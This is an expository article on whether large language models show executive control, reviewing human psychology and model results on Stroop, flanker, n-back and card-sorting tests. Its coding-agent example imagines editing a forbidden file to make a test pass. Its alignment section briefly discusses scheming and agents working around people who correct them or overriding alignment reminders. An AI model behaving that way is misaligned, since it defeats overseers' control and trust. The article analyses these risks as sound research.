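# Evidence for Executive Control in Large Language Models

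## What executive control is and how a language model works

In psychology, executive control, or executive function, is the set of processes by which a person directs other mental processes toward a goal. These include keeping the goal in mind, holding back habits that interfere with it, switching between tasks, and planning ahead. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes behave as if they had executive control too. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model run in a loop, issuing commands and reading the results) to fix a bug in a billing program, and tells it not to change the file settings.py because another team owns it. The agent opens files, runs tests, tries a repair and undoes it. By the fiftieth step, the instruction is tens of thousands of words back. The latest text the model has read is the error message from a failed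 test, which mentions settings.py, and changing one line of that file would make the test pass.

If the agent leaves the file alone, it seems to have followed an early instruction despite a strong pull to do otherwise, as people do when they use executive control. But there are simpler explanations. The software around the model may have copied the instruction back in at every step, or training may have made the model unlikely to edit any settings file, whoever owns it. To tell these explanations apart, we need a definition of control made without reference to machines and some idea of what happens inside a model between steps.

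### Executive control in people

The concept of executive control grew out of work on brain injury. Some patients with frontal lobe damage do well on intelligence tests but cannot manage their own lives. Although they keep their knowledge and skills, they have lost the ability to direct them.

In the 1980s the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a mechanism in which most everyday action runs on schemas, learned routines that a situation triggers, as a pile of dirty dishes triggers washing up. When several schemas compete, a fast automatic process lets the most active one win and suppresses the others. A slower system, the supervisory attentional system, acts when the situation is new, an error needs correcting, or a strong habit must be overridden. It works only by raising or lowering the activation of schemas, so that a weaker but more suitable one can win. When it lapses,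 habit takes over, and someone who meant to drive to the shops drives to the office instead.

Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed a neural account of executive control in 2001. They argued that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal, and that this pattern biases the competition between responses elsewhere in the brain. The usual example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word RED printed in blue and has to name the color of the ink. Reading the word is the more practiced response and would win if nothing interfered, but the goal biases the competition toward naming the color.

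How many such functions are there? Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tested three candidates on 137 students, with three tasks for each:

- Shifting is moving between tasks or mental sets. In one task students went down a list of numbers, adding 3 and subtracting 3 by turns, and the score was the extra time this took compared with doing only one operation.
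- Updating is replacing old information in working memory with newer, more relevant information. Students watched a stream of words and had to recall the last animal, the last metal and so on.
- Inhibition is deliberately holding back a dominant response, as in the Stroop task.

Any single task also draws on eyesight, vocabulary or arithmetic, so the researchers statistically estimated what the three tasks for each function had in common and compared those common factors. The factors correlated at between .42 and .63. A model with three separate but correlated factors fitted the data significantly better than one that treated them as a single ability or one that treated them as unrelated. The functions therefore overlap but are separable, and a person can be fairly good at one and poor at another. *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, a later systematic review of 46 samples and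 9,756 people, found that the most frequently accepted model varied with age, with only one or two factors in preschool children.

Adele Diamond's 2013 model is now a common way to organize the components of executive control. As Malloy-Diniz, Miranda and Grassi-Oliveira (2017) summarize it in *Executive Functions in Psychiatric Disorders*, the core components are working memory, inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility, and planning, reasoning and problem solving build on them. Working memory here means briefly holding information while changing or using it. Cognitive flexibility includes set-shifting, the ability to abandon a rule when feedback shows that it no longer works. The characteristic failure of set-shifting is perseveration, which means continuing to follow the old rule despite that feedback. Malloy-Diniz and colleagues also say that psychologists have no agreed definition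 of executive functions, so whether a machine has them depends partly on the definition used.

Miyake and colleagues make two points that matter for testing machines. The first, which they call task impurity, is that executive functions can be observed only through their effects on other processes, so a low score on a single test need not mean weak control. The second is that a test's name is a poor guide to what it measures, even in students, whose minds at least resemble those of the people who designed it. Psychologists often describe the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of disks and pegs, as a test of planning, but in this sample inhibition predicted performance. This is probably because most people make whichever move looks closest to the goal, and have trouble when the right move leads away from it.

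### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. A long answer and a day's work by an agent both consist of this step repeated many times.

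Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, and an operation called attention lets each token draw on the activations of the tokens before it. The last token's activations at the top layer determine the model's prediction of the next token. The context window is the text that a model can read at once. It has a maximum length, and text outside it has no effect on the output.

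Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so the activations of early tokens stay the same as later tokens arrive. The software can therefore store the intermediate results for the old text in a cache and compute only what is new. The cache saves a great deal of time but adds no information, because running the same text through the model again without it produces the same numbers, apart from rounding. The stored results can still include information that the model has not written down. The activations for a sentence at step three may contain information that the sentence doesn't, such as a half-formed plan, and the computation at step fifty can use them directly.

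Nothing else carries over. The weights, the numbers that training fixed, do not change while people use the model. When a user sends a second message, the software gives the model the whole conversation again with the new message at the end, and the model computes its reply from that, whether or not it uses the cache. In the billing example, the ban on editing settings.py exists at step fifty only as tokens near the start of the window and as activations computed over those and later tokens. If the software trims the old text to save room and removes the ban, the model has no other record of it.

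A model's context window is roughly like working memory, since it holds both information and goals. But Miyake and colleagues separate updating from storage, and they count updating as executive because the person actively replaces information that is out of date. A context window only accumulates text. If a user gives a delivery date in one message and corrects it in the next, both dates stay in the window, and the model has to favor the right one every time the date comes up.

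Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers refine it on examples of good behavior and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score highly with human raters or automatic checks. Post-training is what makes a model treat "do not edit this file" as an instruction to follow rather than a sentence to continue. It can also create habits that conflict with such instructions. An agent rewarded for making tests pass learns a strong tendency to do so, which in the example pushes it toward editing settings.py.

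Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A single pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, and writing lets the result of one pass feed the next. Later tokens can also draw on activations that were never expressed in the text, so a reader's comment under *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, an essay from February 2026, goes a little too far in claiming that a model has to emit a token to make and record a decision. The comment gives this as the reason written reasoning is full of tics such as "But wait!" Writing a decision down still helps, because people can read it and it survives if the software recomputes everything from the text. Some products delete the reasoning once the answer is complete, which also deletes any plan that existed only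 there.

The last component is the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. At each step it assembles the text, calls the model, runs any command it finds in the output, and adds the result to the text for the next call. Most harnesses also do other things, such as repeating the task at the top of every prompt, keeping a to-do list in a file, compressing old material into a summary, or calling the model a second time to check its work. A psychologist would count much of this as executive function if a person did it.

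### The view that executive function is a missing part

Seth Herd, who built neural network models of human thought for about 23 years before turning to AI safety, has made the fullest case that language models lack executive function and that a harness can supply it. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, written when GPT-4 was new and hobbyists were running it in a loop with a script called AutoGPT, he argued that a language model by itself is like a person with excellent automatic language skills and no executive function. In an ordinary chat, the user supplies that function by setting the goal, writing the prompt, judging the answer and deciding whether to try again.

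AutoGPT moved those jobs into software. After the user entered a goal, a script prompted the model to break it into subgoals. Each subgoal led to an action, such as a web search, and the script called the model again to check whether the subgoal was complete. The script then tried again or went on to the next subgoal. AutoGPT also kept text files from earlier steps as a memory and put passages that matched the current situation back into the context window. Herd calls this kind of combination a language model cognitive architecture. According to the short entry *Language model cognitive architecture*, the model does much of the cognitive work, and the other components make the whole system goal-directed.

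Part of Herd's evidence was how AutoGPT failed. It got stuck in loops and wandered off task, and he compared the wandering to that of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a set of deeper structures that help select actions. He suggested having the system check whether its recent steps look repetitive and keep bringing the long-term goal back into the context window. He suspected that models had no equivalent of executive function, but granted that, depending on the definition, they probably had some limited aspects of it.

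Herd's claim that a model gets one pass to make a decision and cannot choose to think first is out of date, because reasoning models now think at length before answering. His February 2026 essay, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, makes a narrower claim about skills for managing one's own thinking. It relies mainly on a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The models were capable of useful checking and planning but often failed to do it when a problem called for it. The study also gives reason to doubt that scaffolding will fill the gap. When the researchers prompted models to use the kind of thinking that had helped most on a task, performance improved substantially in some cases and got worse almost as often. In a copy of his research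 summary from September 2026, Herd still credits current models with "very little executive function."

His argument makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. A harness that keeps restating the goal may improve an agent whether the model inside has no control or a fair amount, just as a shopping list helps both forgetful and organized people. So an agent's improvement or success inside a harness is weak evidence either way about whether the model has control of its own.

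### The prompt-following explanation

The alternative to executive control is that a model's apparent control is a learned response to cues in the current text, and disappears when those cues change. This view is plausible because the text that models learn from is full of people who state goals, stick to them, notice mistakes and change course. A system that only continued text plausibly would therefore show many of the same signs of control, and post-training then rewards those signs. Herd points out that models behave as if they were following goals and checking logic, but that skilled automatic behavior in humans looks like that too. An experienced driver, for example, brakes, signals and merges to reach a destination with hardly any executive involvement.

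A model could have executive control even though every output depends on its prompt. The prompt and the weights are all it has to compute from, apart from the chance in picking each token. If dependence on the prompt ruled out control, no experiment could count in favor of it. The same reasoning would also count against control in people, whose behavior in a Stroop experiment depends on the experimenter's instructions. Where a goal came from therefore tells us little. It is more useful to ask whether the goal organizes behavior against other cues or is simply another cue that wins when it happens to be the nearest or strongest.

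Patients with prefrontal damage illustrate the second possibility. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which such patients had to find their way to a new destination but often ended up at a familiar place instead. They did better when someone frequently reminded them of the goal or when they rehearsed it aloud, but an uninformative warning signal did not help. So they could use the goal when it was fresh, but could not keep following it against habit. A language model would have a similar problem if it obeyed every instruction in the latest message but lost track of those from an hour ago, and a harness that repeated the goal at each step would hide the problem.

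Healthy people show a milder form of the same difference. They take longer to switch between tasks when they have to keep track of the switch themselves than when an external cue indicates the next task, a finding from the 1970s cited by Miyake and colleagues. Cued and self-driven control differ by degree in people, so there is no reason to expect an all-or-nothing answer for models.

### Five marks of control

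The table lists five signs that prompt-following is the worse explanation of an agent's behavior, each with an example from the billing program.

| Mark | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The goal still governs behavior after a long stretch of other material, with no reminder | At step fifty, having seen the ban once at step one, the agent still leaves settings.py alone |
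| Override | The goal wins against a response that habit or a nearby cue favors more strongly | The error message points to settings.py, and the agent looks for a repair elsewhere |
| Updating | Behavior changes when feedback or new information makes the old rule wrong | The user writes that the other team has released the file, and the agent starts to consider edits to it |
| Transfer | The same control appears under new wording and in new tasks | "Leave the settings as they are" works as well as "do not edit," and so does a ban on emailing a certain client |
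| Internal cause | A state inside the model stands for the goal, and changing that state changes the behavior | Researchers weaken the activations that encode the ban, leave the text as it was, and the agent edits the file |

Persistence means something different for a model than for a person. A person's working memory fades within seconds without rehearsal, whereas attention in a transformer can in principle reach the first token of the window as well as the last. Distance from the original instruction hurts performance mainly because of the text in between, so a test that fills the gap with blank or irrelevant text is easier than one that fills it with competing instructions. To demonstrate override, the experimenter has to show that the habit really is stronger by measuring what the model does without the goal. For example, an agent that leaves settings.py alone shows override only if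 it would otherwise have edited the file.

Tests of persistence need to be paired with tests of updating, because a system that never let go of a rule would pass any test of persistence but would be perseverating. Testing for transfer guards against memorized answers, which are a much worse problem for models than for students because the training text probably includes published descriptions of the classic psychological tests, along with their answers.

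The fifth mark needs the most care, because even a reflex reaction to the last line of the prompt has an internal cause in the activations. To meet it, the model must have a state that represents the goal, outlasts the words that set it up, and steers the response to cues that would otherwise lead elsewhere. Moskovitz and colleagues built a small system in which this is simple to test. One neural network learns a compressed set of default habits, and a second can overrule it. They trained the system to navigate to whichever of two places a cue indicated, with one place coming up more often than the other. The intact system could reach either place. With the second network removed, it went to the more frequent one regardless of the cue, which was still in its input. The researchers knew where control was in this system because they had designed it. Nobody designed a separate controller into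 a language model, so researchers have to find out whether training produced anything that does the same job.

Most evaluations test less than the marks of executive control require. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties. One is executive functions, whose main parts are planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. The appendix adds setting and maintaining goals, resolving conflicts between responses, and working memory. They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults on tasks that the system's developers have not seen. Burnell and Kelly (2026), who announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, counted executive functions among the five abilities where good evaluations are scarcest.

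The framework deliberately judges what a system accomplishes and leaves open how. For comparing products that is a sensible choice, and it spares the researchers from having to decide whether silicon can do things the way brains do. It also means that a system could outscore nearly everyone on executive functions by following prompts very well. The first four marks could all come from tests of this kind, if the tests were hard enough. The fifth could not. (Formal measures of goal-directedness, and accounts on which a model merely plays a goal-seeking character, carve up the question in other ways.)

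### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and how an agent fails depends on how firmly it holds its goals. An agent with weak control stops following the ban on settings.py around step thirty, repeats a failed repair, or finishes a different task from the one it started. The damage can be serious, but the remedies are fairly ordinary, such as shorter tasks, reminders, or a second system that checks the work. An agent with strong control and a slightly wrong goal is harder to deal with, because its work looks orderly throughout and it works around obstacles, which may include the person trying to correct it.

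Herd thinks the first kind of failure deserves more attention than it gets. He believes the most likely route to disaster is "slop, not scheming." Models that cannot catch their own errors would produce persuasive but wrong alignment research, and people would build on it. Scheming, in which a model hides its real aim and behaves well until it has a chance to act, would require a lot of persistence and override. Training models for better executive control should therefore reduce slop but make scheming more feasible.

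The same uncertainty affects one of the easiest safety measures to implement. Herd recommends that a harness put alignment goals back into the context window often enough to guide what the system does. These reminders should work fairly well if models follow the nearest strong cue, but a model that can maintain its own goal against competing cues could override them.

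## Psychological tests of memory and resistance to distraction

Psychologists test executive control with short, repetitive tasks, most of which are easy to present as text. Researchers give a model the instructions and test items, score its answers, and compare the results with published human scores.

| Task | Example item | Correct answer | What it tests in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7 | 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7 | Storage |
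| Backward digit span | 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7 | 7, 9, 1, 8, 2, 5 | Storage and rearrangement |
| Operation span | Does (5 × 2) + 1 = 8? Remember 3. Does 7 + (3 / 3) = 6? Remember 5. | "No" both times, then 3, 5 | Storage during other work |
| Reading span | Does "The soup parked itself in the piano" make sense? Remember "tunnel." | "No," then "tunnel" when asked for the words | Storage during other work |
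| N-back (here 2-back) | G, V, G | The third letter matches the one two steps earlier | Updating |
| Flanker | B B C B B, with one answer for X or C and another for B or V | The answer for C | Ignoring neighbors |
| Stroop | The word RED printed in blue | Blue | Holding back the habit of reading |

The memory tasks are hard for people because the material disappears, and doing a sum in the meantime tends to make them forget it. A language model still has the material in its context window, so forward digit span tests little more than copying. Tasks that require changing the material are more informative.

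### Storing and changing information

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues tested six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on every task in the table except the Stroop. The models, all from 2024, were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. Trivial changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change a model's score a lot, so the researchers averaged results over thirty versions of each prompt.

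All six models repeated a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Reversing the digits was much harder. With 15 digits, accuracy ranged from zero for the smaller Qwen2 model to 83 percent for the larger Llama. The best models still did far better than people, who can reverse about five. Forgetting cannot explain the models' errors, because the digits stayed in their input. A model can copy a list forward by finding the digit it has just written and taking the next one. To reverse the list, it has to take the previous one instead, which models have probably practiced far less.

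Adding a second task between the items hurt recall less. The models recalled 92 to 99 percent of the items in operation span and 66 to 98 percent in reading span, compared with rough estimates of 53 and 48 percent for people. De Langis and colleagues conclude that models generally have more working memory than people do. The models certainly have more storage, but the span tasks require little updating, which is the part of working memory that Miyake and colleagues count as executive.

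The n-back task does require updating, because the letter to compare changes at every step, and the models lost their advantage on it. They scored between 68 and 89 percent at 2-back, compared with about 91 percent for people, and between 67 and 85 percent at 3-back, compared with about 75 percent for people.

A model that always answered "no match" in this task would be right most of the time, so overall accuracy can be misleading. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors separately in *CogBattery*. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, and compared the answers mostly with records of individual people. In the 2-back task, people wrongly reported a match for 7 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, and models did so for 33 percent. Larger models were no better, and seven of the nine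 with at least 27 billion parameters made more of these false alarms than people did.

Some of the non-matching letters were lures, which repeat a recent letter at the wrong distance. Lures are one way to measure proactive interference, in which older information gets in the way of newer information. People reported a match 37 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures. For models the difference was only 5 points, and the only models with a larger difference than people were the three that wrote out their reasoning first. Language models may be especially prone to this interference because old items stay in their context window.

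But memory may not be the only problem. Sixteen of the 54 models gave nearly the same answer throughout, and Hou and colleagues cite earlier research that traced some n-back failures to models misunderstanding the task. The excess of false alarms remained when they excluded those 16 models.

A word-learning test in the same battery showed a similar mix of good storage and poor selection. The list of 16 words stayed visible, and models recalled an average of 13.5 on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. But when given cues, models also produced about 19 words that were not on the list, compared with about one for people.

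Comparisons with human norms are less reliable than they appear in the tables of scores. De Langis and colleagues estimated the human figures from means in older publications, including a study of elderly people for backward digit span. On operation span, whether models outscore people depends on which models and which human data are compared. De Langis and colleagues put the human score at 53 percent, but it is 76 percent in the data Hou and colleagues used. The six models from 2024 scored above 90 percent, but the average across the panel of 54, which includes some very small models, was 58 percent.

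### Ignoring neighboring letters

The flanker task tests resistance to distraction more directly. De Langis and colleagues showed each model a string of 5 to 11 letters and told it to respond only to the one in the center. The neighbors are assigned the same answer as the center letter in a matching string, such as X X C X X, and the other answer in a conflicting string, such as B B C B B. The models scored between 40 and 60 percent on conflicting strings, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people. Even when a model answered correctly, it gave the right answer a lower probability if the neighbors conflicted, so the neighbors were affecting its computation.

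These scores could reflect a failure of inhibition, but a model might also fail because it cannot find the middle of a row of letters, which people can do at a glance. There are only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get 50 percent. Good performance on matching strings does not rule out guessing about the position, because every letter in a matching string leads to the right answer. Some of the written reasoning also suggests that models had trouble finding the middle. One model wondered whether the middle letter might be "the third in the sequence" and not the exact center.

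Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. On conflicting strings, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47 percent, while a version trained on written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 91 percent. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 64 to 99 percent when it reasoned in writing. The Qwen comparison is better evidence for the effect of written reasoning, because the two Llama versions also differed in their training.

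The models often reasoned for hundreds or thousands of tokens on a task that people finish in under half a second. People slow down when the letters conflict, which psychologists take as a sign of control resolving the conflict, but the models used the same laborious procedure for every string and reasoned just as long when the letters matched. Reasoning also did not help reliably on other tests. It helped some weaker models reverse digits, but it did not improve reading span and gave little or no help with card sorting, which tests switching between rules. In many of the failures, the reasoning went in circles without reaching an answer.

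Hou and colleagues tested 54 models on a version with arrows instead of letters. Conflict between the arrows raised the models' error rate by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 5.9 for people, but the difference was not statistically reliable. This average is misleading because many of the models also did badly when the arrows agreed, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Among the 18 models that did better than chance when the arrows agreed, conflict raised the error rate by about 32 points more than it did for people.

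The same battery included a go/no-go task, in which the participant responds to one color and holds back for another. None of the nine largest models responded when it should have held back, whereas people did so 21 percent of the time. People make these errors mostly because they are hurrying, and the text version has no time pressure, so the models' perfect score may not show inhibition.

### Whether the tests measure one ability in models

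Psychologists group these tasks together because people who do well on one tend to do fairly well on related ones. If models' scores were correlated in the same way, a model's result on the flanker task would be evidence about its inhibition in general.

De Langis and colleagues found that larger models had longer memory spans, but models with longer spans did not do better on the flanker or card-sorting tasks, whereas people with longer spans would. They tested only six models, so this evidence is weak. Hou and colleagues checked more carefully, using five tasks that 345 people had also completed. Digit span and n-back are both supposed to measure working memory, but scores on them correlated at .32 across people and only .08 across models. In people, tasks from the same group correlated more strongly with each other than with tasks from other groups. Models did not show this pattern, though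 the estimated difference between people and models was uncertain.

The researchers then sorted all 13 tasks into five groups by the ability that psychologists say each one measures, such as working memory or cognitive control. They tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining one, after accounting for how good the model was overall. The grouping reduced prediction error by 3 percent, but about one in seven random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well, so the reduction could be due to chance. In simulated data with groups as distinct as those in people, the real grouping nearly always beat at least 95 percent of the random ones, so the test could have detected such groups.

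The scores did share a general dimension, which had a correlation of about .8 with model size. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, similarly found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten ordinary benchmarks. They also gave ten models their own set of three neuropsychological tests, and the results correlated at .86 with average performance on standard benchmarks.

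So a good score on a control task may mean little more than that the model is good at tasks in general. Large models might still have better control as well as better everything else, and correlations across models cannot separate the two. But this weakens the case for the common practice of giving a model one well-known test and reporting the result under the name of the human ability.

*CogBattery* includes a betting task meant to measure a model's confidence, but its results can be very misleading. After classifying each string of letters, the model chose a high or low wager. Thirty-seven of the 54 models chose the same wager every time, including one that classified 87 percent of the strings correctly. When the researchers marked the wagers A and B and swapped which letter meant which amount, 30 of 51 models picked the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, so they were mostly choosing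 a letter rather than an amount.

Yet on a separate set of general questions, the probabilities models gave to the possible answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's confidence ratings did. The confidence the same models stated in words was much less accurate. The models therefore had usable information about their own errors that did not control what they wrote, a gap that a test of behavior alone would miss.

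### Naming colors in long lists

The Stroop task, which has attracted more attention than any other test in this group, relies on an asymmetry between reading and color naming. MacLeod and MacDonald explain in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect* that words interfere with naming colors, but colors do not interfere with reading words, which suggests that reading is more automatic. Language models should have the same asymmetry, since their training involves far more reading than color naming.

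Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on images of word lists. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. Each image held between one and forty items, and the model had to either read the words or name the colors. In some lists the words and colors matched, in others they conflicted, and mixed lists contained both kinds. Two further sets used office words or strings of the letter X, which don't name colors.

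The models did well on short lists in which the words and their colors conflicted. GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colors correctly with five words, but 57 percent with ten and 15 percent with forty, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled longer lists better. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives its accuracy as 76 percent at twenty words, and it fell to 24 percent at forty. People stay at around 95 percent even in sessions of up to an hour. When the models failed, they usually read the words instead of naming the colors.

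Performance was even worse on mixed lists, where accuracy on the conflicting items fell almost to zero. Dolan reports 1 percent accuracy for GPT-4o at both twenty and forty words, probably on these lists. Accuracy likely fell because reading the word gives the right answer for every matching item, so the list partly supports the wrong rule.

In January 2025 the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten color words printed in conflicting colors, with no instructions. It identified the Stroop task and began naming the colors, but got three of the ten wrong. Recognizing the test did not prevent errors, although knowledge of famous tests from the training text could inflate scores elsewhere.

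Patel and colleagues conclude that the transformer architecture causes the failure. Their abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes transformer attention as fundamentally limited in resolving conflict over long contexts. Patel told Dolan that attention is a soft constraint that can only give the habit of reading less weight, while a real control mechanism would use the goal to block the habit from the start.

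Many readers objected that the models were out of date. The researchers had partly anticipated this by running a smaller test in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that they found only "slight" improvements. Those models have since been superseded too, and no one seems to have repeated the test with the leading models of 2026 and published the results, so the percentages describe systems that few people now use.

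With its "Thinking" mode on, GPT-5 can write a program to analyze the image and then names every color correctly. Patel considers this cheating, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. He is right about code, at least if the question is about override, because the words don't influence a program that measures the color of pixels. His case is weaker for written reasoning, which he also considers cheating, because a model that reasons in words about each item still has the conflicting word in its input and has to favor the color. The reasoning adds a reminder of the rule, and people also use such reminders when a task gets difficult.

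The architectural claim goes further than the data. Both models are transformers, and both overcame the habit of reading when the lists were short, so the architecture allows some conflict resolution. Patel says "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task" and expects that more training data would let them handle longer lists. But he argues that such training would teach control for this one task, not control in general. An experiment on a single task cannot test that prediction about transfer.

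### Perception, counting or inhibition

A more difficult objection is that the study tested how well the models read images. To name forty colors from a picture, a model must identify each color, keep its place in the list and avoid answering with the written word, and an error could come from any of these steps.

The strings of X's partly answer this. They had as many letters as the color words, and the models named their colors almost perfectly. So the models could generally see the colors, keep their place and write out a long list of answers when the items did not spell color names. heise's *Stroop effect* also reports a drop in accuracy on matching lists of forty words. Reading and color naming give the same answer there, so conflict between them cannot be the cause. Still, most of the collapse depends on the meaning of the words, so critics who attribute all of it to poor vision are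 probably wrong.

Even so, the interference could happen while the model is processing the image. In many models that accept pictures, a separate network turns the image into lists of numbers before the language model combines them with the instruction. If a word's meaning causes information about its color to be lost at that stage, later control could not recover it. Psychologists face a similar problem in people, and *The loci of Stroop effects* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence on which levels of processing contribute to the effect.

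Hou and colleagues used a text-only Stroop task, so poor vision cannot explain the models' errors. Each item gives a word and a label for its color, and the model has to report the label. Accuracy across the 54 models fell from 93 percent on matching items to 56 percent on conflicting ones, compared with a fall from 98 to 93 percent in people. Models answered with the word itself on 38 percent of the conflicting items, while people did so on 4 percent. Some models may have misunderstood which of the two to report, but their consistent tendency to answer with the word is what a failure of inhibition would look like.

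The largest models had much less trouble. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict impaired performance by only about 4 points more than it did in humans, and the estimate was compatible with no difference. These models are also transformers, so their results are further evidence against a purely architectural explanation. The results don't contradict the collapse on long lists, because the text version requires only one answer at a time, not forty in a row.

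Haznitrama and colleagues compared models' performance with pictures and with text. In one task, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The participant opens boxes until they find the token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. The participant has to avoid needlessly searching the same boxes again. The models received the full history of their moves, so they did not have to remember anything. In one condition, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same state. On text versions, the best models matched or outperformed the 11 people in the study.

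The researchers take the gap as evidence that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. Trouble reading the picture explains the gap at least as well, since the same model searched almost perfectly once it had the description. Weaker models also often chose boxes that did not exist or gave answers that the software could not interpret, which suggests they had trouble understanding the task. Stronger models more often erred by returning to boxes that the history showed to be empty or used up. Automatic notes restating the situation at each turn made no significant difference on average.

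Tests like these bear mainly on override, one of the five marks of control, and can provide real evidence of it. GPT-4o read color words almost perfectly when asked to, yet it named 91 percent of the conflicting colors in a five-word list, so the instruction overrode a strong habit. Its failure at forty words is harder to interpret. Researchers could show it the same forty-word image and ask for the color of a single word near the end. A correct answer would mean that the model had kept the color information when it processed the image, but had stopped following the rule as it worked through the list. If it answered with the word instead, the length of its own answer could not explain the failure. The cause would be either how it processes a crowded image or its tendency to read that one word.

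## Psychological tests of switching between rules and tasks

Besides resisting distraction, control requires a model to drop a rule when it stops being right, which is the mark called updating. Someone may announce a new task, as when a user asks for a translation after an hour of arithmetic. Or the old rule may stop working without notice, and the only sign is that the kind of answer that used to be right is now wrong.

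A model can handle an announced switch just by following the prompt, because the latest message states the new task. If the model is told only that its answer was "incorrect", it has to find the next rule by working out which rule it was following and which ones are left.

### How card sorting works

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, is the best-known test of switching rules based only on feedback. The player matches each new card to one of four fixed cards by color, shape or number of symbols. The tester says only whether the match was right, and changes the matching rule without warning.

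In the shortened game below, the fixed cards show (1) one red circle, (2) two green triangles, (3) three blue crosses and (4) four yellow stars. The rule is color for the first four cards and number after that.

| Turn | Card | Player's choice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three red stars | 4 (shape) | Incorrect |
| 2 | Four green circles | 2 (color) | Correct |
| 3 | One blue triangle | 3 (color) | Correct |
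| 4 | Two yellow crosses | 4 (color) | Correct |
| 5 | Four red triangles | 1 (color) | Incorrect |
| 6 | One green star | 2 (color) | Incorrect |
| 7 | Three yellow circles | 3 (number) | Correct |
| 8 | Two blue stars | 2 (number) | Correct |
| 9 | One yellow triangle | 1 (number) | Correct |
| 10 | Four blue circles | 1 (shape) | Incorrect |

The player could not have avoided the error on turn 5, because nothing had signaled the change. The error on turn 6 is perseverative, since the player kept sorting by color after learning that color no longer worked. On turn 10 the player dropped a rule that had just worked three times in a row, which psychologists call failure to maintain set. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish this failure to keep a rule from perseveration, which is a failure to update one.

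### Models that never settle on a rule

De Langis and colleagues gave models 102 cards in one long conversation and changed the rule every 10 to 15 cards. Sorting by color, shape or number always gave a different answer, so a model that followed the wrong rule got the card wrong. Given instructions similar to those people receive, the six text models and two models that accept images got between 12 and 41 percent of the cards right. Healthy adults in an older study got about 77 percent right.

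Six of the eight models scored within a few points of 33 percent, the score expected from picking one of the three rules at random for every card. They also did no better after many cards under the same rule than after a few.

The researchers then gave the models an explicit strategy: keep the rule after "correct," try a different one after "incorrect," and ignore all but the most recent messages. Following this exactly produces about two errors per rule change on average, which would give a score of at least 80 percent. The best score was 52 percent, from the larger Qwen2 model, and some models did worse than before. These are poor results for both executive control and prompt-following, since the models had been told the procedure and needed to look back only one exchange to follow it.

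Written reasoning had mixed effects. A small Llama model trained on written reasoning scored between 14 and 30 percent, depending on the prompt, compared with 28 to 33 percent for the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, reached 53 percent with the strategy, but only 22 percent when the strategy was organized under headings. In one case, Qwen3-8B noted that its last answer had been correct and then wrote, "But maybe the rule changed?", the kind of doubt that can lead a player to abandon a correct rule.

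### Two versions of the same study

An earlier preprint by the same group reports far more perseverative errors. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the same six text models on the same number of cards, and the models answered by the previous rule on 31 to 50 percent of cards. In the published version, they did so on between 0 and 10 percent, and nearly all the errors were of other kinds. The published paper therefore describes models that never learn a rule, rather than the perseverating models of the preprint. Yet both papers define a perseverative error in almost the same words, as answering by the previous rule instead of the current one.

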